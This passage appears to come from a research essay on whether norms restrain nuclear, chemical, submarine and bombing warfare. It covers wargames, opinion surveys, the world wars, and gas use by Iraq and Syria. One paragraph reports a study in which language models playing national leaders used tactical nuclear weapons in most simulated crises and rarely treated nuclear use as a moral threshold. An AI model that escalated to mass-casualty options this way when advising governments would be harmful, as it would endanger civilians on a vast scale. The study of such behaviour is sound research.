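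The DETEX game comes closest to testing whether people would refrain from using nuclear weapons when use would benefit them. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. This suggests that officials needed very strong evidence of a benefit before they would consider nuclear use. But since the players didn't believe in the benefit, the game can't show what they would have done if they had believed in it.

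Players also knew that nobody would really die, but some still found the games realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked on how realistic the games he had played about a year earlier had been. Officials were much more cautious than Stanford University students who played similar games in the 1960s, so public surveys may be a poor guide to what leaders would do.

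In other exercises and planning documents, strategists have often assumed that a government would use nuclear weapons, though no state has done so since 1945. *Politically unthinkable* attributes this difference to scenario writers concentrating on technical questions, such as how many missiles would survive a first strike, and leaving out the political difficulty of ordering one. Scenarios without allies, voters or a divided cabinet omit much of what might restrain a real leader.

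Language models have been far less restrained than the officials were. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. In their written reasoning, the models, especially Claude and Gemini, usually treated nuclear use as a practical matter and rarely as a moral threshold. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that Stanford researchers saw similar escalation in 2024 with earlier models. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne used. His results show how these systems played one particular game, and they matter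 mainly to governments that might take advice from such systems. They are little guide to whether people would hold back, except that knowing a great deal about nuclear strategy, as these models do, is evidently not enough to produce restraint.

### Whether leaders would follow the public

If officials are more cautious than voters, the surveys matter only if voters can influence officials. Between October 2024 and January 2025, researchers tested whether they can, using 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy jobs and 103 members of the British parliament. Each participant imagined being the national security adviser to the president or prime minister. In one scenario, Iran had attacked military bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing about 4,700 troops from the participant's country and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear response had a high chance of destroying Iran's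 chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage. A conventional response had a moderate chance of success and would cause less damage. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

The poll made a large difference. Among American employees, 34 percent were likely to recommend a nuclear strike when the public opposed it and 57 percent when the public supported it. The share rose from 26 to 42 percent among British employees and from 19 to 35 percent among members of parliament. The parliamentary result fell just short of statistical significance because the sample was small.

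A third of the American officials would thus have recommended nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons, even though the public was against it. This is difficult to reconcile with a taboo among officials. But the scenario pushed them towards a strike, because holding back meant going back on the president's or prime minister's public promise of a devastating nuclear response to any chemical attack. The officials were also government employees from an online survey panel, few of whom are likely ever to advise a president on nuclear weapons. They had no time to argue with colleagues and, unlike the wargame players, no opponent who could respond.

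American employees also expected their president to be more willing to use nuclear weapons than they were. When the public opposed a nuclear strike, 48 percent thought the president would probably prefer one, while 34 percent would recommend one themselves. Officials who believe that others have fewer scruples may keep quiet about their own, and the norm could then have less influence in a meeting than the participants' private views would suggest.

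In another scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons against American or British forces and a South Korean port. Participants were more willing to use nuclear weapons in reply. The poll changed the share recommending it by only 9 to 11 points, and the difference was significant only among British government employees. Whatever restrains people from using nuclear weapons first seems to be weaker once an enemy has used them. There is similar evidence from a secret 1977 drill that simulated a surprise nuclear attack on the United States. According to the National Security Archive (2024), President Carter may have authorised a retaliatory launch during the drill.

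Public aversion to nuclear use can also weaken deterrence. In a third scenario, Pakistan had dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian forces, and participants judged whether India would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Among American employees, 61 percent thought retaliation likely if most Indians opposed it, and 82 percent if most supported it. Other countries may therefore doubt the nuclear threats of a democracy whose voters are known to reject nuclear use, which gives its government a reason to play down the norm.

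### After Russia's threats of 2022

In surveys, Russian support for a limited nuclear strike on NATO barely changed between 2021 and 2024, even though Russia's leaders and commentators have repeatedly threatened nuclear strikes since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If such talk makes nuclear use seem normal, attitudes should have shifted, most of all in Russia. In 2021, Smetana and Onderco asked Russians about a limited nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland to avert defeat in a war in the Baltics, and 28 percent agreed with it. When they repeated the question in June 2024, in a survey of 1,600 people through the independent Levada Center, 29 percent agreed (Smetana and Onderco 2024, *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*).

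About as many Russians rejected a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, even though refusing it meant losing Crimea. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no NATO guarantee, so Smetana and Onderco doubt that fear of retaliation alone explains the aversion. Support was somewhat higher, at 36 percent, for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea. These results are some of the better evidence that ordinary people will follow the norm even when it means losing something they value, since most Russians support the annexation of Crimea. As usual under a repressive government, though, people may have been careful about what they told interviewers. That could bias the answers in either direction, because the Kremlin had made the threats but had not told citizens to want a nuclear war.

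Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, which summarises a later article by Smetana and Onderco, attributes the stability of Russian support for nuclear use to two changes that may have cancelled out. Russians had grown more used to the idea of nuclear use, but they had also become more afraid of how NATO would respond. If so, their restraint had come to depend less on moral objections and more on fear, and support for nuclear use could rise if that fear faded.

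Elsewhere in Europe, Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne surveyed the same people in September 2020 and June 2022 for *Hawks in the making?* (2023), and found that overall willingness to use nuclear weapons had risen. Respondents also thought better of nuclear deterrence and were much less keen to see American nuclear weapons withdrawn. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the shift. But the second survey came only four months after the invasion, and alarm at that moment may not have lasted. Lotfian (2025), in *Nuclear Threats in the Ukraine War*, likewise concludes that the taboo has weakened since the Russian threats, although most people still oppose nuclear use.

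*Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026) is the largest test so far. It repeats, with 13,200 people, experiments from before the invasion to see whether the same scenarios now produce different answers. It also includes further experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Researchers presented it at a conference in June 2026, and the abstract describes the method but gives no results. For now, the evidence of change comes from a few countries and is mixed.

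In Battistelli and Farruggia's January 2025 survey of 802 Italians, 81 percent chose the statement that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. Another 10 percent chose the alternative, that they are merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate, and younger people were more likely to choose it. The survey can't show a trend, and its wording probably inflated the majority, since anyone who thought nuclear weapons were different but occasionally justified had no statement to choose. Respondents also gave up nothing by rejecting nuclear weapons in a survey.

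The researchers then asked the 81 percent for their reasons:

| Main reason for rejecting nuclear use | Share of those who call it always wrong |
|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51% |
| Possible retaliation | 15% |
| Immoral in itself | 12% |
| Setting a precedent | 8% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| Illegal | 6% |

Only 18 percent of this group, or about 15 percent of all the Italians surveyed, gave a reason that doesn't depend on consequences, either that nuclear use is immoral in itself or that it is illegal. Most of the others said "always" but gave a reason that might not apply in a particular case. If a government told them that a small warhead would explode far from any town, or that the enemy couldn't retaliate, some of them would presumably have to reconsider.

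## Did norms hold in the two world wars?

The governments that fought the two world wars had to face the consequences of their decisions, unlike people who approve a nuclear strike in a survey or refuse one in a wargame. Before the fighting began, these governments had accepted written limits on gas, submarine warfare and the bombing of towns. Some of these limits held for years, while others failed within hours.

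### The gas ban of 1899

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most of the major powers agreed not to use gas shells, a weapon that no army yet had. The American delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, voted against the ban because he thought it inconsistent to forbid choking men with gas while allowing a torpedo to drown several hundred sailors. Britain joined in 1907, so Germany, France, Russia and Britain had all accepted the ban by 1914.

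The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, whose text is published by the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A government could therefore argue that tear gas was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious, that a shell with a second purpose was allowed, or that a gas container was not a projectile. The ban also applied only to wars between its members, and it lapsed if a non-member joined either side. Under its literal terms, it ended when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, but by then armies had been using gas for two years.

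France and Germany escalated their use of chemical weapons gradually. In August 1914 French soldiers fired cartridges of tear gas, which French police had used before the war, but the gas had little effect. In October, at Neuve-Chapelle, German gunners fired about 3,000 shells containing shrapnel packed in an irritant powder. Spreading the irritant was not the shells' sole object, since they also threw shrapnel. The troops under fire seem not to have noticed the irritant. In January 1915 the Germans fired some 18,000 shells of a stronger tear gas at the Russians at Bolimów in Poland, but the weather was too cold for the liquid to evaporate properly.

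A shell could carry only a little gas, and Germany was short of shells, so the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and released more than 150 tons of chlorine, which kills by damaging the lungs. French and Algerian troops fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the line. Germany could claim that it had not broken the ban, because the wording covered only projectiles and a cylinder is not a projectile.

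Some German commanders had disliked the plan. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria warned that the enemy would copy it and could use gas more often than Germany, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. The British commander in France asked London for a way to retaliate the day after the attack. British troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, and in places it blew back over them. In February 1916, French gunners at Verdun fired shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas. These shells had no plausible purpose except to spread gas, so they violated even the literal terms of the ban, within a year of Ypres.

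This sequence fits poorly with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's expectation that a dispute about what a norm covers will leave the norm robust. Both sides claimed to be following the rules or replying to a breach, and neither rejected the ban itself, yet within eighteen months it protected nobody. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers before the war ended. The norm later recovered, as their theory would predict over a longer period. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gaps in the 1899 ban by prohibiting the use of poisonous gas in war, however it was delivered. It still let states make and store gas, and many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation.

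### Ethiopia and China

The new rule failed its first two tests. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and in December began dropping and spraying mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Italy at first denied using gas, then presented it as a lawful reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but these excluded oil, and the League added no sanctions in response to the gas attacks. In June 1936 the exiled emperor, Haile Selassie, told the League's assembly that groups of aircraft had covered soldiers, cattle and rivers with a continuous sheet of mustard gas. The League lifted the sanctions the next month.

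Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937, first irritants and later mustard gas. China appealed to the League. In May 1938 the League's council restated that international law condemned gas, but it took no action. Japan faced no serious threat of retaliation until June 1942, when President Roosevelt warned that the United States would respond in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally.

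Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account implies that such violations should have spread, and European governments expected them to. Britain had handed out some 38 million gas masks by the Munich crisis of September 1938, and every major army entered the war in 1939 with stocks of gas or the means to make it. Yet none of them made gas part of its fighting in Europe, though the war lasted nearly six years and the two sides broke almost every other limit. One reason may be that neither Ethiopia nor China could reply with gas, so those wars did not show that a state could safely use it against an enemy that also had it. European governments may also have thought of Ethiopia as a colonial war, outside the rules they meant to keep among themselves. On either explanation, a breach spreads less easily if other states see the victim as a special case.

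### Three limits compared

Jeffrey Legro compared the gas ban with two other interwar limits in the study that introduced his three measures of strength. The rule on submarines was the strongest on paper, and one of the most specific rules of war. It dated from an unsuccessful treaty of 1922, reappeared in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and became a separate protocol in 1936 that more than forty states had accepted by 1939. According to the wording Goodman gives in *The Ethics of War and the Law of the Sea*, submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships, and no warship could sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

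The gas ban was the second strongest, weakened by the reservations and because the United States and Japan were not parties to it. The limits on bombing were the weakest. The Hague rules of 1907 protected "undefended" towns, but few people could say what that meant once bombers could fly over the defences. A more detailed code drafted in 1923 never became law.

The submarine rule was the strongest of the three on paper, but it was the first to fail. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, killing more than a hundred people. The captain had acted against orders, apparently mistaking the liner for an armed warship, and Germany denied responsibility. But the German navy then removed its own restrictions one after another, and by mid-October its submarines could attack almost any British merchant ship without warning.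 The limits on bombing, the weakest of the three on paper, restrained Britain and Germany against each other until the spring of 1940.

Legro's explanation is organisational culture. An armed service trains its people, buys its equipment and writes its plans to suit the kind of war it believes in, and when a crisis comes it recommends what it has prepared. It also tends to read the enemy's actions in that light. Legro worked from prewar plans, manuals and exercises, and in outline his reading was this:

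| Armed service | What it had prepared to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| German navy | Send submarines against merchant shipping | Dropped the submarine rule within weeks |
| British navy | Fight enemy fleets, with submarines in a minor role | Largely kept the rule until April 1940 |
| American navy | Use submarines to support the battle fleet | Ignored the rule from the first day |
| British air force | Win by bombing the enemy's homeland | Bombed German industry from May 1940, then city centres |
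| German air force | Mainly support the army | Held back from British cities until late summer 1940 |
| Armies, on gas | Treat gas as an awkward extra | Did not make gas part of their fighting in Europe |

British submarines went on observing the rule for seven months, even though Germany had already broken it and Britain could have hurt Germany by sinking the ships that brought it Scandinavian iron ore. Legro thinks this is because the navy's leaders had never taken submarines seriously as a way to attack merchant shipping.

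He tested the two explanations on eight cases, each covering one country's policy on one kind of warfare. With partial matches counted as half, norm strength fitted three and a half cases and organisational culture fitted seven.

### The American submarine campaign

Neither explanation fits the American case. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its Pacific forces to wage unrestricted submarine and air warfare, and their submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships. Norm strength predicted restraint, because the United States had promoted the submarine rule since 1922 and had entered the First World War mainly because of German submarine attacks. Organisational culture also predicted restraint, because American captains had trained to scout for battleships and attack warships.

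The Diplomat's *Adapting to Change* (2013) treats this as a feat of improvisation by a large institution that found a new strategy almost overnight. The historian Joel Holwitt traced the order to decisions made before the war. According to Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, he found that it came from naval commanders acting on a plan they already had, not directly from Roosevelt. Both accounts can be true, because the navy had planned the decision without preparing the force to carry it out. Its torpedoes often failed to explode, and in the first year of the war it replaced many captains for being too cautious. Their caution is good evidence that Legro described the navy's culture correctly. That culture slowed the campaign but didn't stop the admirals from ordering it.

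The United States had unusually much to gain and little to lose by breaking the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. Japan depended on imported oil, rubber and ore. The attack on Pearl Harbor had crippled the American battleships, leaving submarines as one of the few ways to strike back. Germany and Britain had already broken the rule, so the United States would not be setting a precedent. Japan could do little in return, since its submarine force preferred to hunt warships and would have struggled to cut American supply lines.

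### How much Legro's score can bear

Eight cases are very few. Predicting each outcome by coin toss would get seven or more of the eight right about 3.5 percent of the time (9 chances in 256), so a score of seven looks better than luck. But if a critic recoded two of the successes as failures, leaving five, coin tosses would do at least as well 36 percent of the time. Some cases could reasonably be recoded. The German air force counts as restrained although it had bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam the following May. The argument for excusing Warsaw is that it was a defended city under siege. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. Britain and Germany each refrained from using gas partly in response to the other's restraint.

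Legro's comparison is also a little unfair to norms. It gives each rule one level of strength, so it predicts the same conduct from every country, whereas organisational culture can differ from one service to the next. When two countries treated the same rule differently, the prediction from norm strength had to be wrong for at least one of them, while the prediction from culture could be right for both.

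Another difficulty is that a norm may act by shaping military culture. Armies neglected gas partly because it was unreliable and unpleasant to handle, but officers also found it dishonourable, and governments saw little point in paying for a weapon they had promised not to use first. Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the ban, argues that this stigma helps explain why armies were so poorly prepared to use gas. If he is right, some of the effect that Legro attributes to culture was due to the norm.

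The main alternative to both is deterrence, which explains the record on gas well. Italy and Japan used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind and did not use it against those who could. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve gas the Allies knew nothing about, but in 1943 a chemical expert told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. The expert was wrong, and his mistake may have saved many lives. Moral scruples cannot explain Hitler's restraint on the battlefield, since his government was murdering people with gas in extermination camps at the time.

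Churchill was ready to spray mustard gas on Britain's beaches if Germany invaded in 1940. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on German cities. He thought it absurd to bring morality into it. He wrote that bombing open cities had been forbidden in the previous war but was now a matter of course, and compared the change to fashions in skirt length. The chiefs advised against gas because it would bring retaliation without winning the war. At least on paper, Britain held back almost purely out of prudence. But Churchill evidently expected moral objections from the people around him, since he took the trouble to dismiss them.

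Deterrence can also explain the submarine war, including the American case that Legro's account could not. A rule is easiest to keep when each side would suffer about equally from its collapse, which was rarely true of submarine warfare. The British blockade had largely driven German merchant ships off the oceans by the end of 1939, so Germany had few left to lose, while Britain depended on imports. In the Pacific, the United States was less exposed than Japan.

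Bombing is harder to explain by deterrence. Britain and Germany could both bomb each other's cities, and British planners had feared that two months of air attack would kill 600,000 people, about ten times as many as German bombing killed in Britain during the whole war. Fear of retaliation should have kept both sides from starting, but it did so only for a while.

### From stray bombs to burning cities

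On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians from the air, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. For the first winter of the war, the British air force attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany. No single decision ended the limit on bombing civilians.

The escalation began with errors. On 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west, German crews who had lost their way bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people, and Berlin blamed the enemy. Four days later, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while the city was negotiating its surrender. A signal to turn back reached only some of the aircraft. More than 800 people died, but newspapers in Allied countries reported 30,000 deaths.

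On 15 May the British cabinet allowed raids on oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The bombing of Rotterdam made this easier to justify, but ministers mainly wanted to slow the German advance into France. The targets were military by the standards of the time, though the bombers flew at night and could seldom find them. On 24 August German crews aiming at industrial sites along the Thames dropped bombs on London. Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin for the next night. The raid did little damage, but Hitler promised on 4 September to wipe out British cities, and the mass bombing of London began on 7 September.

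Each side described its raids as retaliation. That was partly true, but it also helped commanders justify attacks they already wanted to make. The German air force was failing to defeat the British fighters and hoped that attacking London would bring a decisive result. After German bombers killed more than 500 people in Coventry in November 1940, the British sent over a hundred aircraft to Mannheim in December with orders to aim at the centre of the town.

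Britain next changed what it counted as a target. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Butt, examined photographs taken by bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets. Only one in three of these bombers had come within five miles of the target. The air force kept bombing, because this was then almost the only way Britain could strike at Germany and the whole service existed to do it, but it switched to targets it could hit. A directive of 14 February 1942 made the morale of the civilian population, and of industrial workers in particular, the main object of the campaign. The head of the air force, Charles Portal, added a note to make clear that the aiming points were to be built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories.

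After that the limit on bombing no longer protected anyone in a large German city. Raids on Hamburg in July 1943 started a firestorm and killed roughly 37,000 people. The American air force kept to a doctrine of precision in Europe, although it often bombed through cloud by radar, with much the same results as area bombing. It gave up precision over Japan, where its commanders argued that industry was scattered among small workshops in people's homes, which made whole districts military targets. On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned down much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The United States was already destroying Japan's cities when it dropped the atomic bombs five months later, which helps explain why so few officials thought the bombs needed a special justification.

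Dothan (2026), in *The Way to Hell*, uses the bombing of cities as one of three examples of how severe violations of international law spread, along with torture and targeted killing after September 2001. He argues that violations spread because no country wants to be left behind while its enemies or neighbours gain an advantage from breaking the law. This fits the early use of gas very well, and it fits bombing from the autumn of 1940. It fits the first months of 1940 less well, because the important events then were a navigation error, a missed signal and a false casualty figure. The pursuit of advantage explains why each side was ready to believe the worst about the other and act on it, but not what started the process.

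Accidents don't always have this effect. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship, the *John Harvey*, in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs, in case Germany used gas first. The gas injured more than 600 people and killed over 80 servicemen. Either side could have used the disaster as a reason to start chemical warfare, but neither did. Legro's argument probably explains part of this, since no powerful service on either side was waiting for permission to use gas, whereas the British air force had spent twenty years preparing to bomb Germany. The line against gas was also clearer, and after 1925 it could not be moved gradually, as the limit on bombing could. A bomb that misses a railway yard and hits a street looks much like one aimed at the street, so a series of misses could move the limit on bombing without anyone openly crossing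 it.

Even so, the norm against bombing civilians did not disappear. British ministers kept assuring Parliament that the air force was attacking military and industrial targets, which they would not have needed to say if nobody cared about civilians being bombed. Baker (2023), in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, concludes that the norm became very weak in both world wars but survived. She measures its strength by how often states and international organisations endorse it and criticise violations, and by how far treaties and courts have adopted it. She finds that its strength rises and falls with enforcement, and that the leading power of the day often weakens the norm instead of defending it.

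Baker thinks the norm's survival counts against Panke and Petersohn, who would have expected it to die. But they expect that of precise norms, and the rule about undefended towns was not precise. Governments could stretch it until it permitted almost anything, and it did not protect the people of Hamburg or Tokyo. Governments tightened it again in 1977, when they agreed on an explicit treaty ban on attacking civilians.

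The postwar trials did not strengthen the norm against bombing civilians. *Aerial Attacks on Civilians and the Humanitarian Law of War* (Lippman, 2002) begins with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was convicted of failing to control troops who mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians. The United States Supreme Court let his conviction stand. But the Allies prosecuted no one at Nuremberg for bombing cities, and doing so would have invited questions about their own raids.

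### Did the submarine rule die?

The Nuremberg tribunal had to address the submarine rule because prosecutors had charged Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, with breaking it. According to the part of the judgment available from the French history site PHDN, the judges declined to convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, because those ships reported the position of submarines by radio and, from October 1939, had orders to ram them if they could. But the judges found that Germany had broken the rule by sinking neutral ships for entering zones it had declared closed. Both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and the governments that wrote the protocol of 1936 knew this and made no exception for them.

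The judges also found Dönitz guilty over his orders on survivors. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British liner *Laconia* and began picking up the people in the water. According to Theatrum Belli, two submarines were still taking them aboard three days later. After an American aircraft attacked during the rescue, Dönitz forbade his crews to save survivors. In the passage on PHDN, the judges answered that the protocol explicitly required a captain who could not rescue a merchant crew to let the ship pass.

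But the judges stated that Dönitz's breaches of submarine law had played no part in his sentence of ten years in prison. They had evidence of a British order, announced in May 1940, to sink ships without warning in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, had also confirmed in writing that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war.

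Panke and Petersohn treat the rule as an example of a norm that died, and it meets their conditions. It was precise, its challengers included the world's strongest navies, and its circumstances had changed. Submarines had no room for a merchant crew and no spare sailors to take over a captured ship. If a submarine surfaced to give a warning, a merchant ship with a gun could sink it, and one with a radio could call for aircraft. Submarines could not attack shipping effectively under any reading of the protocol, so navies that wanted to use them that way had to break it. Ben-Yehuda's *Atrocity, Deviance, and Submarine Warfare* similarly describes how a deviant form of warfare became normal. But a practice can become common without becoming accepted, and Ben-Yehuda still calls the results atrocities.

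Percy and Sandholtz think it is too early to declare the norm dead. No government has repealed the 1936 protocol, and the tribunal treated it as binding law when it could have declared it obsolete. Related rules have also expanded. The ICRC concedes that the protocol "proved insufficient" in the war, but reports that states adopted a new convention in 1949 to protect wounded and shipwrecked sailors and added further protection for civilians in 1977. Percy and Sandholtz see the prohibition on sinking merchant ships at sight as one expression of a larger principle that separates civilians from combatants, and they think this principle has survived the damage.

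The rule still protects some ships, but enemy merchant ships have lost most of their protection. The Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Warfare vs. Enemy Merchant Shipping* imagines the American government repeating its order of 1941 in a war with China, and argues that attacks on enemy merchant ships would now be lawful. This assumes that wartime practice can change the law a great deal, which not all lawyers accept. But even a more cautious lawyer would allow an attack without warning on a merchant ship that is armed, sails in a convoy with warships or passes on military information, and in a major war this would cover a large share of enemy shipping. Neutral ships, hospital ships and people in the water are still protected in law, although a submarine still can't do much for survivors. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* discusses gaps like this in the present rules.

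The rule that governments signed in 1936 was meant mainly to stop submarines from sinking ordinary merchant ships on sight. Panke and Petersohn are close to right that it disappeared, though Percy and Sandholtz are right that some of it remains. No one knows how much the remaining norm would restrain a navy, because submarines have attacked very few ships since 1945 and no government has had to choose between sparing neutral shipping and losing a major war.

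## Does unpunished use of chemical weapons destroy the norm?

Unlike the submarine rule, the ban on gas has had several serious tests since 1945. Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account implies that each unpunished violation should lead to more, until states stop regarding gas as forbidden. That did not happen after the gas attacks on Ethiopia and China in the 1930s. Iraq, Syria and Russia have since used chemical weapons, giving other governments more examples to follow.

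### Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and within two years was defending its own territory. From 1983 it used mustard gas on a large scale against Iranian infantry, many of whom had no proper masks. It added the nerve agent tabun in 1984 and later a second one, sarin. Gas killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. The attack killed several thousand people, most of them civilians.

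In March 1984, UN specialists confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun, and later missions found more evidence. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not name Iraq until 1986, and it never imposed sanctions over them. The United States feared an Iranian victory and was giving Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions. According to an article from The American Legion (2013), the Reagan administration largely downplayed Iraq's use of gas. Western governments did restrict exports of some ingredients, which slowed Iraq's programme but did not stop it.

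For years Iraq denied using gas. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it but said that Iran had used gas first. UN specialists had found Iraqi soldiers injured by gas but could not establish whose gas it was.

Some governments seem to have responded to the unpunished use of chemical weapons by seeking their own. Iran said in 1998 that it had developed them late in the war because the Security Council's inaction left it no other deterrent, and that it gave them up after the ceasefire. Libya reportedly used mustard gas against Chad in 1987. By 1988 American intelligence thought that as many as twenty countries might be developing chemical weapons. Governments that followed this path mostly just acquired the weapons, which the Geneva Protocol allowed, and very few used them.

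### The treaty that followed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed that gap. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them. The OPCW counts 193 member states. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

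*Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) presents the convention as the world's response to Iraq's attacks, but that is only part of the explanation. Diplomats had been working on a treaty since before Iraq first used gas, and the end of the Cold War made it much easier for Washington and Moscow to give up their stocks. Still, the norm survived the muted response of the 1980s and became stronger within a decade, though too late to protect the people of Halabja.

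The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Negotiators left the ban least clear about tear gas, the chemical that armies could most easily obtain. Police may use it on rioters, but armies may not use it as a "method of warfare", a phrase the convention doesn't define. The United States used thousands of tonnes of the tear gas CS in Vietnam, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers, and it still reserves the right to use such agents for tasks like rescuing a downed pilot.

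One reason to ban tear gas in war is that soldiers under attack can't immediately tell which gas they are breathing and may retaliate with something worse. Gas warfare in the First World War began with tear gas, so the danger is probably real.

### Syria

Syria had not joined the convention when reports of chemical attacks began in its civil war in late 2012. In June 2013 the White House said that President Bashar al-Assad's government had used sarin several times on a small scale. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 people died. UN inspectors, who had arrived in Syria a few days earlier to investigate previous attacks, confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

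President Obama threatened air strikes and then asked Congress to approve them. Before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would join the convention and surrender its arsenal. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes Syria's agreement to pressure from both countries and the threat of strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Price argued in Good Authority in 2017 that the deal removed far more of the weapons than bombing could have.

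But by then, government helicopters were dropping chlorine. The UN and the OPCW set up a joint inquiry that could name those responsible, and after it closed, the OPCW formed its own investigation team.

| Attack | Chemical | Finding on responsibility | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | UN inspectors had no mandate to decide | Disarmament deal |
| Three places in Idlib province, 2014–15 | Chlorine | Joint inquiry blamed the government | Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions |
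| Marea, August 2015 | Mustard gas | Joint inquiry blamed the Islamic State | No separate penalty |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Joint inquiry blamed the government | American missile strike on an air base |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force in 2023 | American, British and French strikes within a week |

Russia rejected the joint inquiry's findings and vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Price thinks the failure to respond to the chlorine attacks encouraged Assad to continue and perhaps to return to sarin, a view that fits Panke and Petersohn's emphasis on punishment. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (Kasapoğlu 2019) cites a count of 336 chemical attacks in the war, 98 percent of them by Assad's forces. About nine in ten came after Ghouta, and most involved chlorine.

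The number of attacks suggests that the norm failed, but the death tolls are more ambiguous. No later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. The Syrian government had given up most of its sarin and turned to chlorine, which it could buy legally and which dispersed quickly, making attacks harder to prove. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the threat of force apparently limited how deadly the attacks were but did not stop them.

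Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the strikes of April 2018. The punishment may have worked, but by then the government had also recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had fewer reasons to use gas. According to Hathalyoum, the researchers who counted the 336 attacks urged the United States and others to go further and strike the military units that launched them.

In April 2021 the members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state. It was a small penalty for a government that had survived two rounds of missile strikes. They restored the rights in July 2026, nineteen months after rebels overthrew Assad. Syria's new government is now helping inspectors find what he hid. In August, OPCW teams verified that it had destroyed 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's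 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November, Syria's state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). The 2013 deal was therefore less complete than it looked, although Assad could not use the 1,300 tonnes he had given up.

### Russia in Ukraine

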